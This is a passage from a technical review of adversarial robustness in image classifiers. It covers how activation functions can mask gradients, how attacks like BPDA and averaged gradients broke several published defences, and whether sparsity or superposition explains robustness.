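Saturation reduces an activation's slope to zero or nearly zero. The sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) has a slope of 0.25 at z = 0 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at z = 20. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny slope doesn't weaken the attack as long as the sign is correct. But software usually computes the slope as s(1 − s), and above about z = 17 ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to 1. The computed slope is then exactly zero and gives PGD no direction. A capped ReLU has zero slope above its cap even without rounding.

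An attacker can get around this with BPDA, but the choice of substitute slope matters, as the three-unit network shows. With every unit capped at 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the gradient at (0.5, 0.2) is zero, although moving to (0.4, 0.3) lowers the output from 0.4 to 0.3. If the attacker ignores the cap when computing the gradient, the result is (2, 0). The attack then darkens only the first pixel, and the output stays at 0.4. Now suppose the attacker uses the slope of a smoothed cap,

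s(10z) − s(10(z − 0.2)),

which is largest between 0 and 0.2 and fades on either side. The three units get slopes of 0.006, 0.222 and 0.041, and the gradient becomes (0.187, −0.175). The attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which is the worst permitted perturbation.

Jumps in the loss can make the gradient point against the overall trend. Suppose that as a pixel brightens, the loss falls by 0.1 over each stretch of 0.01 and then jumps up by 0.2. The slope is −10 almost everywhere, so an attacker who follows the gradient to raise the loss darkens the pixel. But brightening the pixel by 0.06 raises the loss by 0.6, an average slope of +10. An attacker can find this trend by comparing the loss at two points that far apart.

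When an activation function is random, the gradient from one pass depends on which units are active, and the next pass may use different ones. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many passes. If the passes are independent, averaging over 20 reduces the noise to about 22% of that in a single gradient, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 10%.

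### Activation pruning: broken, repaired and broken again

Dhillon and colleagues tested stochastic activation pruning with an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random passes at each step. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255).

That result came from a faulty copy of the defence. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020), Dhillon, the defence's designer, and Carlini, one of its attackers, report that the copy did not average the network's output over many passes, as the real defence does. This made the copy less accurate on clean images, and Carlini had doubled the number of draws per layer to bring clean accuracy back to about 83%. More draws mean less pruning. In a wide layer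 with as many draws as units, a unit of average size survives about 63% of the time, and with twice as many draws it survives about 86%.

The 2018 attack, which averaged the gradient, had defeated only a weakened copy of the defence. Against the correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 passes, the attack no longer worked, and accuracy stayed at the level the designers had claimed. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced its target class on fewer than half of the images.

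Dhillon and Carlini then computed adversarial images on the same network without pruning. The pruned network classified 70% of these images as the target class. As with the tent networks, this transfer showed that the pruned network's gradients were misleading. When they kept the pruning for computing the output but left it out for computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

### What happened to k-winners-take-all

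Tramèr and colleagues attacked the two ResNet-18 networks that Xiao and colleagues had released, each with a tenth of its units active. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. When they plotted the class scores along a random direction, they saw plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The largest perturbation in that plot was 0.1% of the pixel range, about a thirtieth of the budget.

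They therefore estimated the trend across many plateaus at once. At each step, they sampled 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the budget and combined the results into one smoothed gradient. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained network, and from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinarily trained one. The build-up of errors that Xiao and colleagues had relied on did not occur, because this attack smooths the network as a whole instead of each layer.

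Croce and Hein independently ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained k-winners network with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. The table compares this network with the one from Mądry and colleagues at nearly the same budget.

| Attack | k-winners-take-all (%) | Mądry and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.28 | 87.14 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99 | 44.75 |
| PGD, rescaling-proof loss | 32.34 | 44.28 |
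| FAB | 79.28 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack, no gradients | 20.44 | 53.10 |
| All four combined | 18.50 | 44.04 |

Square Attack was by far the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks against the k-winners-take-all network, although it was the weakest against the Mądry network. FAB, which approximates the network as linear, did not fool the k-winners network on any additional images. AutoAttack as a whole revealed most of the false robustness, but it left accuracy at 18.50%, far above the 0.16% that remained after the attack designed for jumps in the activation.

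The original tests had failed for several reasons. Xiao and colleagues used gradient-based attacks and adversarial images made for other networks, but no attack that queries the network's outputs directly. Their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and were not repeated. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that two of the original attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, minimize the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while the budget limited the change to each pixel. This mismatch may partly explain why Carlini–Wagner seemed so weak.

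The adversarially trained k-winners network ended up far less robust than a ReLU network with the same training, which had kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests. This is probably because adversarial training relies on an attack to find the perturbations the network learns from. If jumps in the activation function prevent PGD from finding harmful perturbations, the network trains mostly on harmless ones. Athalye and colleagues had found the same problem with thermometer encoding, which uses step functions to turn each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Its designers claimed 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it was combined with adversarial training. BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

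### Tests for any activation claim

A reader can often find signs of gradient masking in published results, although every check has blind spots.

Gradient-free attacks should normally do worse than attacks that use gradients. When they do better, as with k-winners-take-all, the gradients are misleading. Their failure against a defence is much less informative. Croce and Hein tested a 2020 defence by Chan and colleagues that kept 71.43% accuracy under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, but only 0.26% under all four of their attacks combined. A new activation that gains a few points under Square Attack may therefore have gained nothing against a stronger attack.

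Transfer attacks, which use adversarial images made on another network, offer a similar check. The best source for these images is the same network without the suspicious component. That version is available when the component was added after training, as with activation pruning, MeanSparse and JumpReLU. A separately trained ReLU network is a worse source, because two networks with the same architecture can learn very different internal features. The adversarially trained k-winners networks passed the transfer test. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claimed accuracy below roughly 50%.

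Extra steps and restarts help when an attack is heading in the right direction but stops too soon. One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions, had a reported accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 26% by tripling PGD's step size, then to 10% by running 250 steps, and to 7% by repeating the attack three times. A different attack then fooled the network on every remaining image. But extra steps help little when the gradient is wrong, as with the 400 steps used against k-winners-take-all and the 10,000 used against activation pruning.

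When an activation gives wrong gradients, an attacker can compute them through a smoothed surrogate instead. Athalye and colleagues replaced a step function with a ramp, and they found that the surrogate often works only if it is limited to the gradient computation, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Using the surrogate in the forward pass as well means attacking a different network. If the attack fails, the surrogate may be at fault, so the failure doesn't show that the network is robust. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often performs worse than the ordinary gradient unless the attacker applies it very carefully, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend it only as a last resort.

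### When even an unlimited attack fails

The simplest check is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The network must then assign every image to the same class, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. At 255/255 there is effectively no limit, as in the unbudgeted S-ReLU tests, so any accuracy above zero means the attack has failed.

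Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found such failures in undefended networks. They trained classifiers to decide whether a ballot bubble was marked, using 40×50-pixel greyscale images. They trained some networks only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, and others also on hundreds of thousands of artificial borderline marks. They then ran AutoAttack's version of PGD on 1,000 clear bubbles, half of them marked, with two loss functions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

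| Network and training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | score difference | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
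| VGG-16, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 100 | 49.2 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | score difference | 100 | 49.5 | 0 | 0 |

With cross-entropy, the first ResNet-20 seemed immune to any change. The second appeared to become more robust as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255, which is impossible because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

The cause was the same rounding of the cross-entropy gradient that Croce and Hein had found in a published defence. For one image, the ResNet-20 gave scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank". The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero and the other probability to one, which made the gradient exactly zero. For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the smaller probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, and the gradient was still usable. Starting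 the attack from a random point may not help, because the gradient can become zero again after the first step.

Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by having the attack use the difference between the scores, which skips the conversion to probabilities. AutoAttack's second PGD uses a related loss,

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 9, 5 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if every score is multiplied by 100. With only two classes, there is no third score for the denominator, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator.

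This matters for comparisons between activation functions because a new activation can change the size of the class scores. A network whose scores are much larger than another's may look more robust under PGD with cross-entropy for that reason alone. But the failed test doesn't show how much of the measured robustness is false. The first ResNet-20 withstood the stronger attack on 99.5% of the images at 16/255, while the second had no robustness even at 4/255.

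### A defence that passed AutoAttack

A network can also pass the large-budget test and still mask its gradients at the usual budget. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and takes class scores from several layers. It combines the scores with an operator called CrossMax, which adjusts them and keeps the third-highest score for each class. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" with an unlimited budget produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were informative. The network also did well under AutoAttack without adversarial training.

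Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, retested it on 100 images at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random passes | 27.5 | 19.5 |
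| Best combination of attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 51 points, came from removing CrossMax while computing the adversarial images. Like k-winners-take-all, CrossMax selects values by rank, so the gradient for a class passes through whichever layers currently hold the deciding ranks. The gradient therefore jumps when the ranks change, although the output doesn't. Testing on 100 images leaves several points of uncertainty, which is small compared with the drop.

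Zhang and colleagues also used a check that Zimmermann and colleagues had devised for testing attacks. The tester retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. A sound attack should therefore find one for every image. The attack from the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

Fort found a bug in the first version of the retest that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and now recommend saving the adversarial images and measuring them with a separate program. This bug and the faulty copy of activation pruning are good reasons to check reported breaks as carefully as reported defences.

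RobustBench excludes random networks like this one, so this case isn't typical of every AutoAttack result. But AutoAttack also overstated the robustness of k-winners-take-all and MeanSparse, which aren't random.

### How well tested each activation is

The activation functions in the earlier sections have faced tests of very different strength.

| Activation | Strongest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
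| GELU, ImageNet | AutoAttack | 9.1 points above ReLU |
| Swish with a sharper bend, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 1.2 and 3.4 points above ReLU in two studies |
| SiLU, ImageNet | PGD, 200 steps | 9.3 points above ReLU |
| S-ReLU, tent, JumpReLU | short or poorly suited attacks | gains unconfirmed |
| SPLASH, SARAF | mostly weak attacks | gains unconfirmed |
| Sparta | AutoAttack at twice the usual budget | 0.4 points above ReLU |
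| Stochastic local winner-takes-all | AutoAttack's PGD, averaged over 20 passes | 79.0% accuracy, unconfirmed |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | BPDA | gain of 2.1 points became a loss of 0.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | attack built for its jumps | 0.16% accuracy |
| Stochastic activation pruning | BPDA | 0.1% accuracy |
| MaxMin, Householder | proof | certified accuracy holds against any attack |

Some of the unconfirmed gains may be real. JumpReLU's would be among the easiest to check, because the network before its threshold was raised is nearly identical and has ordinary ReLU gradients. An attacker could compute adversarial images on that earlier network, or attack the thresholded network using ReLU's slopes in place of JumpReLU's, much as Dhillon and Carlini did with activation pruning.

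The 79.0% for stochastic local winner-takes-all is especially doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack kept improving until they averaged about 100 passes, five times as many as in the test that produced this figure. Activation pruning also shows that averaging may not be enough. A stronger attack could keep the random choice of unit in the forward pass and compute the gradient from the probability-weighted average of each block.

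The case for smooth activations is stronger than their place in the table suggests, although none of these studies reports an attack designed for them. Softplus, Swish and GELU have no jumps or randomness, and they level off only for very negative inputs, where ReLU's slope is exactly zero. An attacker therefore gets at least as much gradient information from them as from ReLU. GELU's result under AutoAttack on ImageNet is also evidence against gradient masking.

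If anything, the ReLU networks in these comparisons may have less informative gradients than the smooth ones. Xie and colleagues found that smoothing the gradient slightly strengthened their single-step attack on an adversarially trained ReLU network. The effect is small and would probably shrink with more steps, but an ordinary attack may slightly overstate ReLU's robustness and so understate the advantage of a smooth activation.

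## Is sparsity itself what helps?

Robust networks are often sparser than ordinary ones in some respect, but this doesn't show that sparsity causes robustness. It may, but robust training may instead make networks sparse, or a third property, such as low sensitivity to each pixel, may lead to both. Adding sparsity will make a network more robust only if sparsity is the cause.

### Silencing units in the three-unit network

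At the image (0.5, 0.2), the three-unit network outputs 1.0, of which unit 1 contributes 0.7 and unit 2 contributes 0.3. The gradient is (2, 0), so with ε = 0.1 the worst drop is 0.2, or 20% of the output. If the layer keeps only its most active unit, which is unit 1 for every permitted perturbation, the output falls to 0.7 and the gradient becomes (1, 1). The attacker can still lower the output by 0.2 by darkening both pixels by 0.1, but this is now 29% of the output.

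Silencing unit 2 reduced the output by 30% but left the sensitivity unchanged, because the two units had been partly cancelling each other, as in the earlier threshold example. The result changes if both units respond to the second pixel in the same way, for example if unit 2 has weights (1, 1) and a bias of −0.4, which keeps its output at 0.3. With both units active, the gradient is then (2, 2) and the worst drop is 0.4, or 40% of the output. Keeping only unit 1 lowers the worst drop to 0.2, or 29% of the remaining output.

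Sparsity therefore lowers relative sensitivity when the silenced units contribute a larger share of the gradient's ℓ1 norm than of the output. Weakly active units are the best candidates for silencing because an active ReLU unit has a slope of 1 whether its output is 0.01 or 10. A weak unit adds little to the output, but its weights count in full in the gradient. However, training determines whether those weights add to the other units' weights or cancel them.

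The example also shows that a gradient can be sparser without being smaller. The gradients (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same ℓ1 norm, so an attacker who can change every pixel does equal damage with either, although half the entries of the first are zero.

### Networks with a few dominant neurons

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which a few neurons in each layer hold most of the weight, so whole neurons can be deleted to compress the network. It finds that this kind of sparsity makes networks easier to attack.

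Their theory builds on the ε‖v‖₁ formula. If an attacker can change each input to a layer by at most ε, the pre-activation of one unit can change by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. For example, suppose a layer has 100 units with 100 inputs each, and the sum of the squared weights is fixed at 100.

| Where the nonzero weights are | Size of each | Largest change in one pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
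| all 100 units, 100 weights per unit | 0.1 | 10ε |
| 4 units, 100 weights per unit | 0.5 | 50ε |
| 4 units, 4 weights per unit | 2.5 | 10ε |

Concentrating the weights in four units makes those units five times as sensitive. If each unit also relies on only four inputs, the increase disappears. Two kinds of weight sparsity can therefore have opposite effects. Barsbey and colleagues proved a bound that follows the same pattern. It grows as fewer units dominate a layer and shrinks as fewer weights dominate within each unit.

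Their experiments agreed. A penalty on individual weights compensated for the harm from dominant neurons when the attacker could change each pixel only by a limited amount. It didn't help when the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length and the network had a few dominant singular values, the other form of compressibility in the study. A layer with a large singular value stretches perturbations strongly in one direction.

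The argument depends on the fixed sum of squares. Deleting some units without changing the rest wouldn't make the remaining units more sensitive. Their sensitivity increases when their weights grow to compensate for the deleted units. Group lasso, the standard penalty for encouraging neuron sparsity, also shrinks the weights overall, which has the opposite effect. With this penalty, a ResNet-18 became slightly more robust at very low penalty strengths, but less robust as the strength increased.

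For a whole network, the theory multiplies the layers' sensitivities and corrects for how well their dominant directions line up. In a test on small networks of varying compressibility, the resulting upper bound was about ten times the actual increase in loss under attack. But the two had a correlation of 0.947, so the bound ranked the networks well.

Barsbey and colleagues also checked whether attacks use the dominant directions. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, holding the sum of squared weights fixed. As they increased a penalty that concentrates the singular values, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The adversarial perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant directions and shifted the hidden activations further, relative to those from the clean image. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, at least in a small network.

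### Results on larger networks

The effect also appeared in transformers pretrained on ImageNet. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer, a related design, on SVHN, with increasing strengths of the neuron-sparsity penalty. Their default perturbation budget for networks without full adversarial training is 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean (%) | ViT, robust (%) | Swin, clean (%) | Swin, robust (%) |
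|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The ViT lost 27 points of robust accuracy and 9 points of clean accuracy. Almost all of the loss came at strengths of 0.01 and above, so mild sparsity did little harm. The Swin results are clearer evidence because robust accuracy fell by 30 points while clean accuracy barely changed, which a general failure to learn the task can't explain.

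Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-18 even after adversarial training, the usual defence, at 8/255. In ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks, the decline also appeared under AutoAttack and the gradient-free Square Attack, so a change in how well gradient-based attacks work is unlikely to explain it.

Barsbey and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many different images. Concentrating the weights in a few neurons made networks more vulnerable to both universal and ordinary attacks, while increasing the overall size of the weights made them more vulnerable only to ordinary ones. This may be because the same neurons dominate for every image, which would let an attacker change every image in the same direction.

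This result doesn't directly apply to sparse activations. A neuron whose weights are all near zero contributes almost nothing for any image, so the network always relies on the same few neurons. k-winners-take-all and sparse coding can choose different units for different images, so every unit in the layer can be used for some of them. The compressibility study is strong evidence against making a network robust by concentrating its weights in fewer neurons, but it doesn't show whether sparsity that varies with the image could help.

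### Pruning individual weights

Claims that weight sparsity improves robustness date back to at least 2018, when Yiwen Guo and colleagues published *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. Later findings were mixed. Barsbey and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which moderate sparsity helped but extreme sparsity made networks fragile again. They also cite benchmarks in which pruning methods designed for robustness did only marginally better than methods based on the weights alone.

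The 100-unit example suggests why results differ. Removing individual weights can lower a unit's ℓ1 norm and therefore its sensitivity, but the benefit disappears if the remaining weights grow too much or a few units dominate the layer.

Barsbey and colleagues pruned whole filters from adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, and none of the pruned networks beat the unpruned baseline in clean or robust accuracy. A network trained with the neuron-sparsity penalty withstood heavy pruning better, but its robust accuracy before pruning was lower than the baseline's. Fine-tuning after pruning created a further vulnerability, as robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy.

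The number of deleted filters doesn't determine robustness by itself, because the method of pruning also matters. Barsbey and colleagues got better clean and robust accuracy at the same overall pruning ratio by removing filters from each layer according to how much of the layer's total weight would remain, and by penalising large differences among the strongest filters during training.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) trained networks on images from several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and compared each weight's gradients across the domains. The method is more likely to remove a weight if two domains push it in opposite directions. With 80% of the weights removed, the networks kept over 98% of their original accuracy on an unseen domain, while pruning by weight size did significantly worse. With 40% removed, the networks exceeded their original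 accuracy.

Sazdar and colleagues also report greater robustness to adversarial perturbations. Even if that gain holds under strong attacks, it may come from removing weights that encode unreliable patterns. Crediting sparsity itself would require showing a similar gain when the same number of weights is removed at random or by size.

### Superposition and sparse features

Another explanation of adversarial examples involves sparsity in the data. Many researchers who study how networks work internally describe a layer's activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and its strength reflects how strongly some property is present in the image. If most features are absent from most images, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

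Overlap lets an attacker activate a feature falsely. Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others. An ordinary image contains two of the others at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the first feature's reading, and a bias of −0.2 removes this error. An attacker starts from an image with none of the features and adds each of the 50 at strength 0.1. These small changes add up, as small changes to many pixels do, and raise the reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which leaves 0.3 after the bias.

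Elhage and colleagues proposed a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it more thoroughly in the same kind of toy network. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden values and then tries to reconstruct the input:

h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, with features present between 10% and 100% of the time. To measure superposition, they divided the sum of the squared weights by 20, the number of hidden dimensions. Each feature the network represents has a vector of length close to 1, so this gives roughly the number of features per hidden dimension. They then attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input and measured the reconstruction error.

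Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, but vulnerability dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Activating one feature in a pair pushes the other's value below zero, and the ReLU then sets that value to zero, so the overlap does little harm.

Feature sparsity describes how often each property occurs in the data, not how many units respond to an image, so this result doesn't show that sparse activations make a network fragile. In the toy network, the hidden layer has no activation function, so even a single active feature usually makes all 20 hidden values nonzero. Gorton and Lewis expected that having fewer active features would by itself make the network more robust, because fewer output ReLUs would pass on a perturbation, but the networks became more vulnerable.

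Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given data sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in a pair they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others. Alternatively, adversarial training may also improve robustness in ways unrelated to overlap.

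### Why robust training reduces superposition

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposed that adversarial training makes a network abandon features that an attacker can easily change. The network then has fewer features to fit into the same space, so they overlap less. On this account, dropping fragile features both increases robustness and reduces superposition, so the reduced overlap need not be what makes the network robust.

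To test this, Elimadi built the toy network's data from 30 robust features, whose values were multiplied by 6, and 70 non-robust features, whose values were multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of data sparsity tested. At the two highest levels, where features were absent 88% and 90% of the time, the ordinarily trained network dropped none.

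The perfect match is less surprising given the relative sizes of the features and the attack. At 90% sparsity, an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19, while the attack budget, a tenth of the average input length, is about 0.95. The attacker can therefore erase or invent such a feature with a fifth of the budget. Dropping the feature also adds little error, because the squared error is 900 times smaller than from dropping a robust one. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards features too weak to defend. Real networks may have fragile features that are much more useful, and dropping those would hurt performance more.

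Elimadi also selected the range of sparsity, keeping to levels at which the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features than the ordinary one and excluding the extremes, where the two behaved more alike. A second finding, that dropped features overlapped more harmfully than retained ones, is harder to interpret because it relies on directions rescaled to equal length. A dropped feature is by definition one whose weights have shrunk almost to zero, so its remaining direction may mean little.

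### Sparser gradients after adversarial training

The evidence that adversarial training produces sparsity is stronger for input gradients, partly because there is a mathematical reason to expect it. The ε‖v‖₁ formula implies that training against per-pixel attacks penalises the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and ℓ1 penalties favour vectors with many zeros.

Two gradients of Euclidean length 1, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), have ℓ1 norms of 1 and 1.41. If models with these gradients would classify the training images equally well, training against per-pixel attacks favours the model with gradient (1, 0), because its ℓ1 norm is smaller. An attacker limited by Euclidean length can do the same damage to either model, so training against that attacker does not favour the sparse gradient.

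Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Their theorem covers a training objective closely related to adversarial training, with weight decay. As the training data and the layer grow, and the perturbation budget and weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, training selects one that minimises

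average ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · (complexity of f),

where α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to the perturbation budget, and the complexity is the smallest weight-decay penalty needed to represent f.

They also experimented with deeper networks and standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks with different budgets, using five random seeds per budget. Larger budgets gave a smaller average ℓ1 norm and more gradient entries near zero. Pretrained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet showed the same trend.

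Counting the entries below a threshold can be misleading, because shrinking the whole gradient pushes more entries below it. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the Euclidean norm and so does not change with the gradient's overall size. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the budget, but it did not rise under adversarial training with a Euclidean budget or under stronger weight decay.

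The sparse gradients seem to come from the particular penalty that training against per-pixel attacks imposes, which also lowers the network's sensitivity. Training against Euclidean attacks did not produce sparse gradients, as it should have if robustness in general were the cause.

### Activations that are easier to reconstruct

The evidence for activations is less direct. No one can count the features in a real network, so researchers use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary, much as sparse coding does for images. More superposition should make the activations harder to reconstruct, because there are more features to describe and they interfere with one another.

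Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on the activations of ResNet-18 classifiers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with different Euclidean budgets. When the autoencoders could use the same number of dictionary entries, they reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations first, so a difference in overall scale doesn't explain the result. They took the lower error as evidence of less superposition and had no alternative hypothesis for it.

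A later experiment, on a language model rather than an image classifier, suggests an alternative. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small on the same text with and without adversarial perturbations. The autoencoder's mean squared error was 1.1601 for the ordinary model and 1.1293 for the adversarially trained one, 2.65% lower. The difference is small but held across three autoencoder seeds.

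Elimadi also found that the variance of the activations became more concentrated in a few directions as adversarial training grew stronger. Such activations are easier to reconstruct even if their features overlap just as much. The lower error in ResNet-18 might have a similar cause, so it isn't firm evidence of reduced superposition. Elimadi also cites earlier work in which adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features a model represents, contrary to the pattern in the toy networks.

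Gorton and Lewis found that in the last stage of ResNet-18, a clean image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, an FGSM image 128 and a PGD image 351. Strong attacks therefore seem to activate many features that the original image didn't, and the encoder gap in sparse coding limits this kind of change. Counting the features activated by random noise of the same size would help, because an autoencoder may activate more features on any unfamiliar input.

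### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would have to vary sparsity and robust training independently in the same image classifier. One could train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the activation max(0, z − κ), adjusting κ during training to keep the share of active units at 50%, 25% or 10%. Fixing that share would prevent the network from offsetting the threshold with larger weights. The activation is continuous, so attacks would not encounter the jumps that made the original tests of k-winners-take-all unreliable. For comparison, other networks would use an ordinary ReLU, with the share of active units left uncontrolled.

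Three changes to training would then lead to different results under each explanation.

| Change | If sparsity causes robustness | If adversarial training produces sparsity as a by-product | If low sensitivity causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force fewer units to be active, with the same adversarial training | robust accuracy rises | no gain | no gain |
| Strengthen adversarial training but hold the share of active units fixed | much of the usual gain disappears | the gain remains | the gain remains |
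| Penalise the input gradient's ℓ1 norm, without adversarial images | a gain only if fewer units become active | activations stay as dense as before | activations become sparser and robust accuracy rises |

The explanations can overlap, so the results might fall between these predictions. Each setting would need several random seeds, because differences of a point or two could arise by chance. Penalising the gradient can make it uninformative, so the tests would need both a gradient-free attack and adversarial images computed on the other networks.

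Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Barsbey and colleagues forced networks to rely on fewer neurons and found that these networks were less robust, but the neurons were the same for every image. Lunk and colleagues tested an objective that penalises sensitivity, but measured the sparsity of gradients, not activations. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a real network. The share of active units is much easier to control, so the main obstacle to this experiment is the computation needed to train the networks.

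## How large is the effect beside data, model size and training?

Designers could use the computation needed to compare activation functions to train a larger network or to train on more data instead. If that brings much larger gains, the activation function is a minor choice and they can keep ReLU. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) came close to this view after training more than 150 robust networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They found that the choice of activation matters and that SiLU did best, but wrote that ReLU remains a good choice overall.

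### Activation functions under identical training

Gowal and colleagues changed the activation function in a WideResNet-28-10 and kept the rest of the adversarial training the same. They did this first with only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then with 500,000 extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled by a separate classifier. Their attack combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with a third attack that targets the wrong classes in turn. On a published network, robust accuracy was 53.38% under their attack and 53.42% under AutoAttack, so the two are nearly interchangeable.

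In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) later compared six activation functions on the smaller ResNet-18, training it on CIFAR-10 with each one before adding their operator. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and found it almost equal to robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack. All figures in the table are robust accuracies in per cent at 8/255.

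| Activation | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 only | WideResNet-28-10, extra photographs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80 | 58.41 | 47.77 |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00 | 58.55 | – |
| SiLU | 51.40 | 59.54 | 48.54 |
| GELU | 50.66 | 59.37 | 49.12 |
| Softplus | 50.61 | 57.83 | – |
| ELU | 49.20 | 56.48 | 46.65 |
| Swish with a learned α (PSiLU) | – | – | 48.02 |
| PSSiLU | – | – | 48.03 |

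With the extra photographs, SiLU led ReLU by 1.13 points. Without them, Gowal and colleagues report a lead of 0.8 points in their text but 0.6 in their table. The order of the other functions changed between the two settings, mainly because GELU moved from just below ReLU to almost a point above it. Softplus is as smooth as SiLU and GELU but trailed ReLU both times, so Gowal and colleagues doubted that smoothness itself improves robustness.

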